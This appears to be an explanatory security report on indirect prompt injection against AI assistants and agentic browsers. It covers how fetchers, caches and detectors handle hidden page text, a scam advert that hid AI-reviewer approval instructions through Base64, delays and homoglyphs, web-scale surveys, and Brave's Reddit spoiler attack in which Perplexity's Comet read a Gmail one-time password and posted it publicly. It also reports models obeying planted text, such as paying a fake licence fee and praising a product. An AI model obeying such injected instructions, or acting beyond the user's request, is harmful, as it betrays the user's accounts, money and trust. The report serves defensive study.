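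A fetcher could switch to a real browser when a download looks empty. Zhang simulated this with a combination of simple checks, including one for pages with fewer than 930 characters of text. The checks flagged 20% of pages, and using the browser for those reduced the share of unusable pages passed on unnoticed from 25.7% to 7.8%. This approach took an average of 5.8 seconds per page, compared with 20.6 seconds for rendering every page.

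This would also expose the agent to instructions planted in text that scripts add, but only on flagged pages. On other pages, the agent would still receive only the source. A site's operator could influence whether a page is flagged by changing how much text is in the source. A security team would then have to test such a tool on both flagged and unflagged pages.

### Instructions that a script adds or removes

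A fetcher of the kind that Chen and colleagues tested receives the text of the page source outside script tags. It therefore misses any text that scripts add to the DOM, but still receives any text that scripts remove from it.

The first of these differences accidentally protects the user. Instructions added by scripts will not reach OpenAI's, Anthropic's or xAI's fetcher as long as these fetchers behave as they did in autumn 2026. This probably also keeps out much third-party material, because advertisements and embedded widgets usually arrive through scripts. Chen and colleagues did not test advertisements, which they name as a next step. The protection would end if a company began rendering pages to give better answers, and DeepSeek and the other assistants that already run scripts do not have it.

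The second difference, which code 2 on the kettle page illustrated, helps the attacker. Alpar's first experiment nearly tests this, because the source contained a false reference number that a script replaced. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity, Meta AI, Copilot and Grok all reported the false number, which a person with an ordinary browser would not have seen once the script had finished. But the user had asked for the reference number, so the experiment shows that the replaced text reaches the model, but not whether a model would obey an instruction delivered this way.

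HTML's `noscript` tag has a similar effect without needing a script to delete anything. Browsers show the text inside it only when JavaScript is switched off, which is rare among human visitors. In Writesonic's test, four of the six assistants received this text. Resoneo also found that the fetchers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google read text in `noscript` tags.

Alpar's earbud experiment tested whether AI assistants would obey hidden instructions. Each page contained a paragraph that CSS had moved far off the screen. It told AI assistants to call the earbuds the best available and to end the answer with a code unique to that page. Of the nine assistants that fetched a page, only Mistral's followed the instruction, adding the praise and the code to an otherwise critical summary. Claude, Grok and Kimi warned the user about the hidden paragraph. The wording was deliberately obvious, so the result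 is weak evidence of how assistants handle subtler instructions, and nearly every assistant was tested only once.

No assistant was seen to both report the false number in the first experiment and obey the hidden paragraph in the second, though combining the two results requires some caution. Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok reported the false number, but did not obey the hidden paragraph when they fetched the second page. Mistral obeyed it, but had run the script in the first experiment, so it might never receive an instruction that a script deletes. ChatGPT did not fetch the earbud page, so its response to the instruction is unknown.

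None of these tests checked whether an assistant would obey an instruction that was in the page's source but removed by a script. Such a test would be simple to run with a harmless instruction, such as a request to repeat a marker code. A server log would show whether the assistant had fetched the page and run the script.

### One stored copy, many users

A fetcher may answer a question about a page from a stored copy instead of visiting the page again. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking about one code on a page and later, from another account, asking about a different code on the same page. The first answer did not include the second code, so if the service returned that code without a new request in the server log, it must have stored the page and not just its first answer.

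The APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reused pages across accounts in every completed trial. Among the consumer apps, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral did so every time, and Grok did so in two of three trials. Gemini reused a page only for the same login, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched the page again for every question.

AI search services keep stored copies of pages for different lengths of time. When Chen and colleagues changed a page, OpenAI began giving updated answers about 30 minutes later, while Anthropic and xAI gave outdated ones for a day or more. Anthropic kept every copy of an HTML test page for over three days. When Chen and colleagues asked about 90 real home pages that change often, Anthropic's stored copy was over an hour old for 65% of the answers and over a week old for 7%.

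A site can send a Cache-Control header to limit how long others may reuse a page. OpenAI's and xAI's services each behaved the same way regardless of which of the 19 tested settings the header used. Anthropic's did too until mid-October 2026, when it began to fetch a page again for every question if the header forbade storing it. Even after that change, it did not follow the rule consistently on a public site.

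A planted instruction can remain a danger after it is removed from a page, because an assistant may answer from a stored copy. Suppose attackers break into a shop's site and add an instruction to the page source at nine in the morning. A customer asks an assistant about the shop, and the service fetches and stores the page. The shop removes the text at ten. In the afternoon, a second customer asks about the same page, and the assistant answers from the morning's copy, which still contains the instruction. If this customer opens the page to investigate, the instruction no longer appears on the screen or in the source. The shop's log also contains no request from the service for the second question.

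A scanner that checks the live page in the afternoon would find nothing either. The stored copy is also only what the server sent to the fetcher, so on a site that shows different visitors different pages, it may never have matched what people saw. Chen and colleagues did not plant instructions or study security, so the example is an inference from how the services handle ordinary text. They do raise the related possibility that an advertisement served to a fetcher could end up in other users' answers.

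Chen and colleagues tested whether one account could receive a page personalised through another account's link, and found no cases of this. The services generally treated each account's link as a different page. Anthropic also removed some tracking details from the address before fetching the page, so everyone received the same generic version.

When OpenAI's service fetched the new version of a page while answering a question, about 60% of the answers still quoted the old version. Chen and colleagues suggest that the tool may answer from its stored copy and use the fetch to update that copy for later questions. They can't see inside the tool, but the outdated answers were faster and used about a third fewer input tokens, as would be expected if the model had not read a new page. If they are right, someone who finds a fetch in the log can't assume that the model read that version of the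 page.

Anthropic's API makes an investigation easier because it returns the time the tool retrieved the page, along with the text. Newer versions of the tool also let developers turn off stored copies. Classmethod's *how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* describes a user whose Claude chat kept repeating an outdated limit from a documentation page, probably because of a stored copy. The author found no way to turn off stored copies in the chat app.

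In the tests, all three companies' services fetched a new copy of a page when a random item was added to the end of its address. An investigator can use this to check what a fetcher receives now, but the answer that raised suspicion may have come from a different copy. To find out what that copy contained, the investigator needs the text that the service passed to the model at the time.

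## A scam advertisement that assembled its instructions in the browser

In December 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam advertisement on the live web with hidden instructions for an AI system that reviews advertisements. A script assembled some of these instructions only after the page had opened. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) analyses the page and twelve other cases.

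### Twenty-four attempts on one page

The page advertised "military glasses" with invented reader comments and a button for a special discount. Pressing it revealed a "Buy Now" button, which led to a shop on another site. A reviewer that doesn't click anything would miss the link to the shop.

The page's code also contained hidden messages for an AI reviewer. They imitated system instructions, claimed that a compliance team had already checked the advertisement and told the reviewer to approve it. If an advertising platform's reviewer had followed these instructions, the platform could have shown the scam to its users.

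Unit 42 counted 24 attempts to deliver this message, which is unusual, since 75.8% of the pages with planted instructions in its data had only one. The attackers had labelled attempts in the code by number and method. "Layer 1", for example, was text at font size zero. The attackers may not have known which form of the page the reviewer would receive, and they needed only one method to work.

Many of the methods need no script. Some hide the message with the styling tricks described for the kettle page, such as moving text off-screen, making it transparent or setting it to `display:none`. Others put the message in a `data-` attribute, where developers normally store values for their scripts, or in a part of an SVG image's code that parsers treat as literal text.

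In further attempts, the attackers altered the text to get past filters that look for set phrases. They put zero-width characters between letters, replaced Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones, split sentences across several HTML elements and used HTML's numeric codes for characters. Any program that parses the page converts the code `&#75;`, for example, to the letter K. A fetcher would pass the ordinary letter to the model, but a scanner that searches the raw source for phrases could miss the instruction, even if it received everything the model did.

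### Decoding, waiting and drawing

The script-based attempts used three techniques. The simplest used Base64, a standard way of writing data with 64 common characters, which turns the harmless marker code `K9-D4HS` into `SzktRDRIUw==`. Anyone can decode this, but a search for the original code will miss the encoded version. The scam page's script contained approval messages in Base64, decoded them in the browser and added them to the DOM as invisible off-screen text. An agent that reads the DOM afterwards gets ordinary sentences. Elsewhere on the page, the attackers left Base64 text in `data-` attributes without a script to decode it, so a model would have had to recognise and decode it itself.

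The script could also wait before decoding. Unit 42 explains that this exploits scanners that inspect a page for a limited time. If a script waits *d* seconds, a scanner last reads the page after *t_scan* seconds and the agent last reads it after *t_agent* seconds, the text reaches the agent and escapes the scanner only if

*t_scan* < *d* ≤ *t_agent*.

A delay therefore helps the attacker only if the agent stays on the page longer than the scanner. This is plausible for a browser agent that spends minutes on a task, but less so for an automated ad reviewer that opens each page briefly, or for the assistants in Writesonic's test, which all missed text that appeared after five seconds.

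In the remaining technique, the script painted text on a canvas, an HTML element for graphics drawn by scripts. The letters are pixels, so the DOM does not contain them as text. Unit 42 notes that some scrapers recover such words with optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text in images, or through accessibility information. The accessibility tree includes the words only if the page also supplies them as a text description. An agent working from screenshots can read the canvas only if it is on the screen. A person could then see the text too, unless the letters are too small or pale for most people to notice.

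The table shows who would receive each kind of text, assuming the script stores its messages in encoded form and the styling hides them from sight but not from the accessibility tree.

| Reader or scanner | Decoded at once, off screen | Decoded after a delay, off screen | Drawn on a canvas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetcher that skips scripts | No | No | No |
| Agent reading the DOM | Yes | If it reads late enough | No |
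| Agent reading the accessibility tree | Yes | If it reads late enough | Only with a text description |
| Agent using screenshots | No | No | If the canvas is visible |
| Person | No | No | If the canvas is visible |
| Scanner searching the page source | No | No | No |
| Scanner that runs scripts and reads the DOM once | Yes | If it reads late enough | No |

A fetcher that doesn't run scripts would miss all three, but it could still receive some of the attempts that need no script. An agent that reads the DOM could receive both kinds. Only an agent that relies entirely on screenshots would be hard to reach, because it sees little that a person wouldn't.

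Using so many methods also makes the page easier to catch, because a scanner has to recognise only one of the 24 attempts. An attacker who used only the script would leave less evidence in the source but would fail to reach any reader that does not run scripts. Researchers would also be less likely to find such a page, so reported cases probably underrepresent pages of this kind.

Unit 42 calls the case a "bypass" in its heading, but it knew of no confirmed success against a deployed ad checker. It does not name an advertising platform that the scammers targeted. It grades the severity of its cases by what the attacker wanted, because defenders seldom learn which attempts work. The page is good evidence that a scammer expected an AI reviewer and put real effort into deceiving it, but the scammer may have been wrong about how such reviewers work.

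### A subscription offer in a script file

Unit 42's other script case is a JavaScript file from LLM7, a site that sells access to language models. The file describes the request limits, speed and features of a "Pro" plan. It also contains instructions for an AI agent to send the user to a subscription page and start a login with a Google account. Unit 42 classifies this as an attempted unauthorised transaction and rates it high severity.

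This is much less clearly an attack than the scam advertisement. In favour of Unit 42's reading, the text pushes an agent towards a paid service that its user may not have asked for. An agent in a browser already logged in to Google might also complete the login without the user noticing. But the plan is the site's own product, and any sales page would send an interested customer to the same place. Unit 42 does not report a false price, a fake product or a payment to a stranger.

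The text's location isn't suspicious either, because the file's path follows the pattern of Next.js, a popular framework that packs page content into script files. Unit 42 labels the delivery method "dynamic execution", as it does for the scam page's decoding script, but for LLM7 the label may describe only how the developers built the site.

Unit 42 does not state whether visitors could read the same words on the page. If they could, the text would not be hidden in the sense defined for the kettle page. It would be a pushy sales message that an agent should check with its user before acting on. Text addressed to AI systems is not always hostile. Unit 42's own article opens with a visible request that AI agents treat its examples as educational and not follow them.

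Unit 42 also found a page selling running shoes that hid text off-screen with ordinary styling, without needing a script. The text posed as an urgent system override and ordered the agent to buy a pair immediately. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the security company Zscaler later linked the same domain to ten GitHub repositories, each connected to a website with instructions for AI agents. This suggests an organised campaign.

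### How often attackers use scripts

Unit 42 gives the share of each delivery method in its telemetry, the data that its company's security products collect:

| Delivery method | Share |
|---|---|
| Visible text | 37.8% |
| HTML attributes | 19.8% |
| CSS that suppresses display, such as `display:none` | 16.9% |
| Text or container of near-zero size | 6.5% |
| Text in the background colour | 4.9% |
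| Off-screen text | 3.5% |
| Others | 10.6% |

The report does not list script delivery separately. Because the shares add up to 100%, script delivery can only be in "Others", so it accounts for 10.6% at most. It could be far rarer, since "Others" must also cover methods such as transparent text.

These shares also depend heavily on where researchers look. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (April 2026) searched an archive of the web and found about half of the planted instructions in the HTTP headers of the server's reply. Unit 42's chart has no category for headers. The study confirmed only 5.1% of the instructions in HTML elements as visible to people, while visible text is the largest category in Unit 42's data. Data from a security company's customers and data from a web archive cover different pages, and neither is a random sample of what AI agents read.

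### A search of 1.2 billion addresses

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* is mainly based on Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that, by its own account, adds more than two billion pages about once a month. The researchers processed roughly half of the October 2025 crawl, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and searched every stored response for them.

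Many matches came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so the researchers grouped the matches by similar surrounding text and code and checked them all. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight affected pages per million. They then searched Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet by network address, and found another 3,312 instructions on 1,757 hosts that the archive had missed, about six times as many hosts as the main search had found. One template, which tells a model to repeat a fixed string forever, accounts for 1,018 hosts in the combined data, so the increase is less significant than it seems.

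Most of the instructions were crude, and 54 templates covered 95% of them. The largest group was meant to make a model produce nonsense. Others were meant to stop AI companies from reusing a site's content or to expose visitors that were bots. Only 13 of 15,387 cases were attempts to steal data. Among the pages from the October 2025 crawl for which the researchers found an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained planted instructions at that time.

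The researchers ran the visibility check described for the kettle page, with headless Chrome and a 30-second wait, only after this search and only on pages with matches in HTML elements. The browser helped them classify instructions they had already found, but it could not help them find new ones. If the scam advertisement had used only encoded text and a script, its stored source would have contained no matching phrase, and the researchers would not have opened it in the browser.

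### What the archive and the search miss

The archive holds what the server sent. Common Crawl lists full HTTP responses and plain text extracted from HTML among its data formats, and Siteline's *Common Crawl*, an entry in a vendor's directory of crawlers, states that the crawler does not run JavaScript. A phrase search of this archive can find instructions written in plain words in a page's scripts, and the study found 318 in JavaScript comments, but the search misses words that a script decodes, assembles from pieces or requests from another server.

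The crawler and the later visit in headless Chrome also miss text that the browser requests only after a click, like code 6 on the kettle page. Neither presses the button, so a longer wait would not help.

A site can also give the archive a clean page on purpose. The crawler sends the name CCBot with its requests, and Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists its network addresses so that site owners can tell the real crawler from imitators. An attacker can use the same information to recognise the crawler and send instructions only to AI agents. The attacker could also exclude the whole site from future crawls by adding two lines to robots.txt, which CCBot follows.

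*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* presents its count as a lower bound because it would miss pages that target agents, as well as text in images, disguised wording and languages other than English. One result also shows that pages that target agents are hard to recognise. When the researchers reloaded the pages in January 2026, 1,583 of the 4,608 instructions in HTML elements had disappeared. The site owners might have removed them, or the pages might have shown automated browsers something else. The researchers reopened pages in a browser with a visible window and checked them by hand, which could expose a site that reacts to headless browsers, but not one that recognises network addresses or had stopped serving the text.

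In April 2026, Google published its own scan of Common Crawl, which it described as an archive of mostly static websites, without most social media. Google searched for well-known phrases, used Gemini to judge whether each match was out of place in its document, and finished with a human review. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and a trap that sent AI visitors to a page of endless text. It also found harmless guidance from site owners who wanted AI summaries to include useful context.

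Google found few attempts to steal data or delete files, and those were unsophisticated. It concluded that attackers had not yet used the advanced methods from published research at scale. That conclusion is reasonable for phrases that appear in the archive's stored text. The scan is much weaker evidence about instructions assembled by scripts, because an attacker able to use advanced methods is also more likely to keep the text out of the source. Google cautioned that its scan might be incomplete.

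Google's count of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google used the same method on each version of the archive, so the comparison is fairer than one between different studies. But it did not publish the number of cases, so the rise could mean a few extra pages or thousands.

A report from the security company Forcepoint had a similar limitation. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Forcepoint searched live pages for trigger phrases and found them in tiny or nearly transparent text, HTML comments and metadata. It also found a message with complete instructions for a PayPal payment. Google mostly saw individual site owners experimenting, while Forcepoint thought shared templates across several domains were a sign of organised tools. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Since both searched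 for known phrases, their agreement doesn't show that attackers rarely use scripts to hide instructions.

### What a better search would cost

A search could avoid the script problem by running every page in a browser before looking for phrases. At 30 seconds per page, 1.2 billion pages would take ten million hours of browser time. The study collected its data in about four weeks with 50 parallel workers. Fifty workers running one browser each would need almost 23 years to run all the pages.

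A random sample would take fewer resources to search, but at the study's rate of eight affected pages per million, a sample of a million pages would be expected to contain only about eight. If a search of that sample found no instructions that depend on scripts, the upper limit on their rate would be about three pages per million with 95% confidence, because the usual limit for zero findings in *n* trials is about 3/*n*. That would suggest that script-dependent instructions are less common than the kind already found, but they could still be on about 3,600 of 1.2 billion pages.

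Even this search would not press buttons or look to websites like a real user's agent. Researchers could find more cases by concentrating on likely targets, such as advertisements, new shop pages and sites that already behave suspiciously, but they could then no longer estimate how common such cases are across the web. Unit 42's collection, which turned up the scam page, cannot support such an estimate either.

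### Whether models obeyed the instructions

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* also tested whether models follow the instructions that its search found. The researchers randomly selected 100 distinct instructions, each with one page that contained it, and asked 13 models to summarise every page in four formats. They ran 5,200 trials and checked each response by hand. Most of the failures in the table occurred because the page was too long for the model.

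| Page format | Model followed the instruction | Model failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text with the HTML tags removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Overall, the models obeyed in 81 trials, or 1.6%. According to the study, the results differ because HTML and snapshots preserve clues about where an instruction was, such as in a comment or a hidden element. Converting the page to plain text removes those clues, so the instruction looks like part of the article, as it did on Saxton's council page.

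The failures explain little of the difference, since excluding them raises the HTML rate only from 1.1% to about 1.4%. But some inputs may also have lacked the instruction. An instruction in an HTTP header can reach the model only through the raw response, and conversion to plain text normally drops HTML comments. The published rates do not separate trials in which the model ignored an instruction from those in which it never received one. The 3.9% rate for plain text may therefore understate how often models obey instructions they have read.

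Obedience also varied by type of model. Models with up to 8 billion parameters obeyed in 4.2% of trials, and in 8.0% when they received plain text. The overall rate was 1.2% for the large open models and 0.6% for both the medium-sized and the closed ones. The closed models pointed out the instruction in about a quarter of their trials. In six trials, a model identified the instruction as an attack but followed it anyway, for instance by switching to German.

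These rates come from a simple task with mostly crude instructions. The only closed models were GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, so the trials did not cover Claude or Gemini. None of the models could take actions. All the instructions came from the phrase search, so the trials included no text that only a script could reveal. The result for plain text should still apply to such text if an agent's software copies everything from the finished DOM into one passage, because an off-screen message decoded by a script would then look like any other sentence.

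A persuasive message can succeed much more often than the 1.6% average suggests. Zscaler tested a live site that posed as documentation for a Python package. Its off-screen text and JSON-LD stated that the developer had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. Zscaler gave an agent browsing and payment tools in a sandbox with no spending limit and ran it with 26 models. Four made the payment (two versions of Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The instruction fitted the task, because a developer might need a licence key, and following it did not require the model to abandon its work.

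The agent's other sources also affected the result. Zscaler tested a fake site for DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text that called the site the official one. When the agent also had the real DeBank site, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared alongside other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone.

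## The Reddit spoiler that gave instructions to Perplexity's Comet browser

Comet is a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, with a built-in assistant that can read pages and operate the browser for the user. In August 2025, Brave, which makes a rival browser, showed that one Reddit comment could make the assistant give a stranger the information needed to take over the user's Perplexity account. The comment was behind a spoiler tag, which hides text such as a film's ending until a reader clicks on it, and the user in the demonstration didn't click.

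### From a summary to an account takeover

Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* describes the demonstration:

1. An attacker comments on a Reddit post and puts instructions for an AI assistant behind a spoiler tag.
2. The user opens the post in Comet and presses the button that summarises the page.
3. The assistant reads the covered comment with the rest of the page and follows its instructions. It opens the user's Perplexity account page and copies the email address.
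4. It starts a new login to Perplexity with that address, and Perplexity emails the user a one-time password.
5. It opens Gmail, where the user is already logged in, and reads the password.
6. It replies to the attacker's comment with the email address and the password.

The user does nothing after step 2. The attacker reads the reply on Reddit and can log in to Perplexity as the user. The attacker needs only a Reddit account, not a website or a server.

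The same-origin policy normally stops a script on one site from reading another site's pages, so a script on Reddit can't read the user's Gmail. Comet's assistant could get Gmail content to Reddit because it opened Gmail as the user would and still had what it read there when it returned to Reddit. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, conclude that in agentic browsers the policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

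Brave was developing a competing assistant, and Chaikin and Sahib do not report how often the attack worked. But Perplexity acknowledged the vulnerability within two days, so the later dispute was about the fix.

### Text in the page, under a cover

Websites can build spoilers in several ways. This simple version, which is not Reddit's own code, covers a harmless marker code:

```html
<p>The thief is <span class="spoiler">K10-V7NB</span>.</p>
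```

```css
.spoiler      { color: black; background: black; }
.spoiler.open { color: inherit; background: none; }
```

The server sends the code with the rest of the page, and the browser draws black letters on a black block. When someone clicks the block, a short script adds the word `open` to the element's class, and the second rule restores the normal colours. The click changes only the styling of text that has been in the browser since the page loaded.

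A person sees the unopened spoiler as a black block, and so does an agent that works only from screenshots. An agent that reads the DOM receives the hidden text, even through `innerText`, just as it would receive white text on a white background. The accessibility tree would normally include the text too, though a well-designed site would leave it out until the user clicks, so that a screen reader doesn't read the spoiler aloud.

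A collapsed panel, like the one with the kettle page's delivery details, is a less dependable place to hide instructions because some tools leave out its contents. An attacker who can only post comments usually can't add such a panel or choose the text colour, but many discussion sites let every commenter use a spoiler tag.

Chaikin and Sahib explain that Comet passed part of the page to its language model without distinguishing it from the user's request. They don't specify which form of the page Comet used, and its code is not public. However, an assistant limited to screenshots would have seen only the spoiler's cover, and their account doesn't mention Comet opening the spoiler.

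If Reddit had kept the comment's text on its server until someone clicked, as the kettle page does with its reviews, the assistant would have had to press a button before it could read the comment and include it in a summary. Long discussion threads often have a "load more replies" button that works this way, so a comment planted among the unloaded replies doesn't reach the browser until a user or an assistant presses the button.

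### News articles behind a pop-up

The Columbia Journalism Review's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025) found the same difference in a case with no attacker. Reporters asked Comet and OpenAI's Atlas browser for the full text of a 9,000-word subscriber-only article in MIT Technology Review, and both browsers retrieved it. The ordinary ChatGPT and Perplexity interfaces could not, and responded that the magazine had blocked the companies' crawlers.

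CJR gives two reasons. The agent in these browsers looks to a website like a person using Chrome, so a rule against crawlers doesn't stop it. The magazine also uses an overlay paywall, as do National Geographic and the Philadelphia Inquirer, which sends the whole article to the browser and covers it with a request to subscribe. The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg use server-side paywalls, which withhold the full text until the server has checked the reader's login.

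The table compares these paywalls with the spoiler and the kettle page. It assumes that nobody has clicked or logged in yet.

| Text | Already in the browser? | Agent reading the whole DOM | Agent using only screenshots | Person looking at the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment under a spoiler | Yes | Receives it | Sees the cover | Sees the cover |
| Delivery details in a collapsed panel | Yes | Usually receives them | Sees the panel's title | Sees the panel's title |
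| Article under an overlay paywall | Yes | Receives it | Sees the pop-up | Sees the pop-up |
| Reviews that the server sends after a click | No | Sees the button's label | Sees the button | Sees the button |
| Article behind a server-side paywall | No | Receives only the free part | Sees only the free part | Sees only the free part |

A paywall overlay or a spoiler hides text only from readers who depend on how the page looks on screen, so an agent that reads the page's text directly can still read what is covered. The overlay therefore fails the publisher, who wants nobody to read the text without paying, while the spoiler helps the attacker, who wants the agent to read the text without the user seeing it.

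Keeping text on the server until a user logs in protects it from outsiders, but not from an AI agent working in that user's session. CJR notes that an AI browser can read an article behind a server-side paywall on behalf of a subscriber who has logged in. The same limit mattered in the Reddit attack. Gmail withholds an inbox until it has checked the user's login, but Comet's assistant read the one-time password there because the user had already logged in.

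### Whether a spoiler counts as hidden

A spoiler arguably hides very little. Any reader, including Reddit's moderators, can open it with one click, and someone who suspects a problem can find the text in the browser's element inspector without clicking.

By the definition used for the kettle page, an instruction is hidden from the user if, by a given moment, the agent has received it and the user hasn't. In Brave's demonstration, the relevant moment is when the assistant starts to act. The user had not opened the spoiler by then, and opening it later would only explain what had gone wrong. The user also had little reason to open it, because spoiler tags discourage readers from looking and people ask for a summary so that they don't have to read the whole thread.

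The objection is stronger for other readers. If one reader in a hundred opens the spoiler, about five of the first 500 people to scroll past the comment will have read it, and any of them could report it. A spoiler therefore hides an instruction from one particular user much better than from a community. An attacker would probably do best in a quiet thread, where few people read the comments but someone may still ask an assistant for a summary. If a site sent the instruction only to AI agents, human readers would not find it, however many looked.

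### Obeying text that anyone could see

The spoiler made the attack harder to notice, but an assistant can also obey instructions in plain view, as Brave found with another AI browser, Fellou. According to Chaikin and Sahib's follow-up, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Fellou showed some resistance to hidden instructions but followed those in a page's visible text. The user did not have to request a summary, because asking Fellou to go to a website sent the site's text to the model.

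Comet had the same weakness before its launch. Perplexity hired the security company Trail of Bits to test the browser in April 2025, and Trail of Bits published its findings in February 2026 as *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*. The testers set up their own pages and asked the assistant to summarise them. They used four techniques, none of which required hiding anything, to get it to open the user's Gmail and send the contents to their server. The techniques were false instructions on how to summarise the page, false security checks, and text that imitated messages from the system or from the user.

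One of these attacks worked only because of accidental spelling mistakes. When Trail of Bits corrected them, the assistant rejected the fake system message as fraudulent. If such a small change can reverse the result, a company can't assume that a model will reject other versions of an attack because it rejected one.

Comet therefore failed in two ways that need different repairs. The assistant received text that the user's screen did not show, and it treated a stranger's words as the user's request.

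Even if Perplexity had given the model only what was displayed on the screen, an attacker could still have posted the instructions openly, far down a long thread that the user would never read in full, or written them in faint text. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib reported that Comet obeyed pale blue text on a yellow background when a user took a screenshot of a page and asked about it. They suspected that text recognition software had picked up words that a person could hardly see.

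If Perplexity had stopped Comet from following instructions in page text but changed nothing else, the spoiler would have been harmless, at worst revealing the end of a film in the summary. The assistant could also still have read covered text when the user wanted it to, for instance to find a delivery time in a collapsed panel. The failure of trust is thus the more serious of the two, but it is also much harder to fix. Brave recommended that browsers clearly separate the user's instructions from the page's contents. In *Agentic Browser Security*, a blog post about the discovery, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) replied "If only it were that easy!" and pointed out that nobody had yet shown a convincing way for a model to tell the two apart.

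The damage also depended on what the assistant was allowed to do. Chaikin and Sahib ask whether a browser needs to open the user's email to summarise a Reddit discussion. Without email access, the assistant could still have tried to follow the comment's instructions, but it could not have read the one-time password.

### Perplexity's repairs in 2025

The dates below come from Brave's two posts, Trail of Bits and PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*.

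| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Trail of Bits tests Comet for Perplexity |
| 9 July | Perplexity releases Comet to subscribers of its $200-a-month plan |
| 25 July | Brave discovers the vulnerability and reports it |
| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledges it and makes a first repair |
| 28 July | Brave tests again and finds the repair incomplete |
| 11 August | Brave gives a week's notice that it will publish |
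| 13 August | Brave's final test suggests that the attack no longer works |
| 20 August | Brave publishes, and later adds that the repair is still incomplete |
| 1 October | Brave reports the attack through screenshots |
| 2 October | Perplexity makes Comet free for everyone |
| 21 October | Brave publishes the screenshot attack |
| 22 October | Perplexity's security team calls prompt injection an unsolved problem |

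Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, credits Trail of Bits with helping the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Brave found a closely related attack 16 days after the launch. Both can be true, because a company can block the attacks its testers found and remain open to similar ones.

The August dispute may have a similar explanation. According to PPC Land, Perplexity's head of communications said "This vulnerability is fixed" and added that the company had worked directly with Brave to fix it. Brave later wrote that Perplexity had not fully mitigated "the kind of attack" described in Brave's post. Perplexity may have stopped the exact demonstration while variations still worked. Brave's broader claim matters more to users, because an attacker can change the wording.

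Neither company explained what the repair changed. Perplexity might have filtered certain phrases, stopped passing text hidden by spoiler tags to the model, or restricted what the assistant could do after a request for a summary. Only the last change would have limited the harm from instructions that the model read and tried to follow.

In late August, the security company LayerX described how a link's address could carry instructions to Comet. PPC Land writes that Perplexity allegedly saw "no security impact" in the finding. By 22 October the company was more candid, and its security team wrote that prompt injection would require continued innovation and collaboration across the industry.

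### What has changed in Comet since

In November 2025, Perplexity gave users more control over actions such as logging in and completing purchases, according to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*. Comet also began to show a record of the assistant's steps. It asks permission before actions such as sending an email, changing a calendar and placing an order, according to a December post by Evoke Security (2025). A request to approve a new login could have stopped the Reddit attack at step 4, because a user who had only asked for a summary would have had good reason to refuse.

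It is less clear how consistently Comet asks for approval. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, states that Comet proceeds on its own once started, whereas ChatGPT Agent stops for approval before sensitive operations. The index may describe an earlier version of Comet. It also found no documented testing by outsiders. Trail of Bits had tested the browser in April 2025, but that audit became public only in the month the index appeared.

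Perplexity also began to scan pages for planted instructions. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Perplexity and Purdue University, describes a defense that treats all web content as untrusted and checks it before the agent's model receives it. The researchers tested more than 20 detection models on pages with instructions in different places. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of attacks a model catches and the share of clean pages it passes. Guessing would score 50%.

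| Where the instruction was | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| `data-` attribute | 91.6% |
| HTML comment | 90.9% |
| Text hidden with CSS | 87.4% |
| Visible paragraph | 74.0–75.4% |
| Visible page footer (15 samples) | 69.1% |

So detectors were better at finding instructions that people couldn't see. Part of the difference probably comes from the wording, because Zhang and colleagues used a language model to blend the visible instructions into the surrounding text but inserted the hidden ones directly. The test had no category for spoilers. A comment covered by a spoiler tag would share features with both groups, since its text is hidden but it appears in a normal place on the page, and most spoilers are harmless.

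Perplexity's detector, which the company uses in Comet, scored higher than the other models. But eSecurity Planet's *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps* reports that the security company Lasso got 36% of its attacks past the detector within hours using standard techniques. That figure is for the detector alone, so it doesn't show how many of those attacks would also have got past Comet's other protections.

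Another kind of fix works without having to recognise an attack. In October 2025, Zenity Labs reported that a calendar invitation could lead Comet to open files on the user's computer and send out their contents. Perplexity changed the browser's code to block the agent's access to local files, and Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* confirms that the block worked in February 2026. The block holds even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. Perplexity can't block access to Gmail in the same way without giving up a main purpose of the product, because users want the assistant to read their email.

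The gap between what Comet reads and what the user sees may have narrowed. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven AI browsers in January and February 2026, Comet did not read hidden HTML elements, though Atlas and Claude for Chrome did. Comet did read parts of the page that the user had not scrolled to. The test doesn't show whether Comet still reads spoiler text, because a filter that drops hidden elements would keep black text on a black block. It would also keep an article covered by a pop-up, which Comet could read in October 2025.

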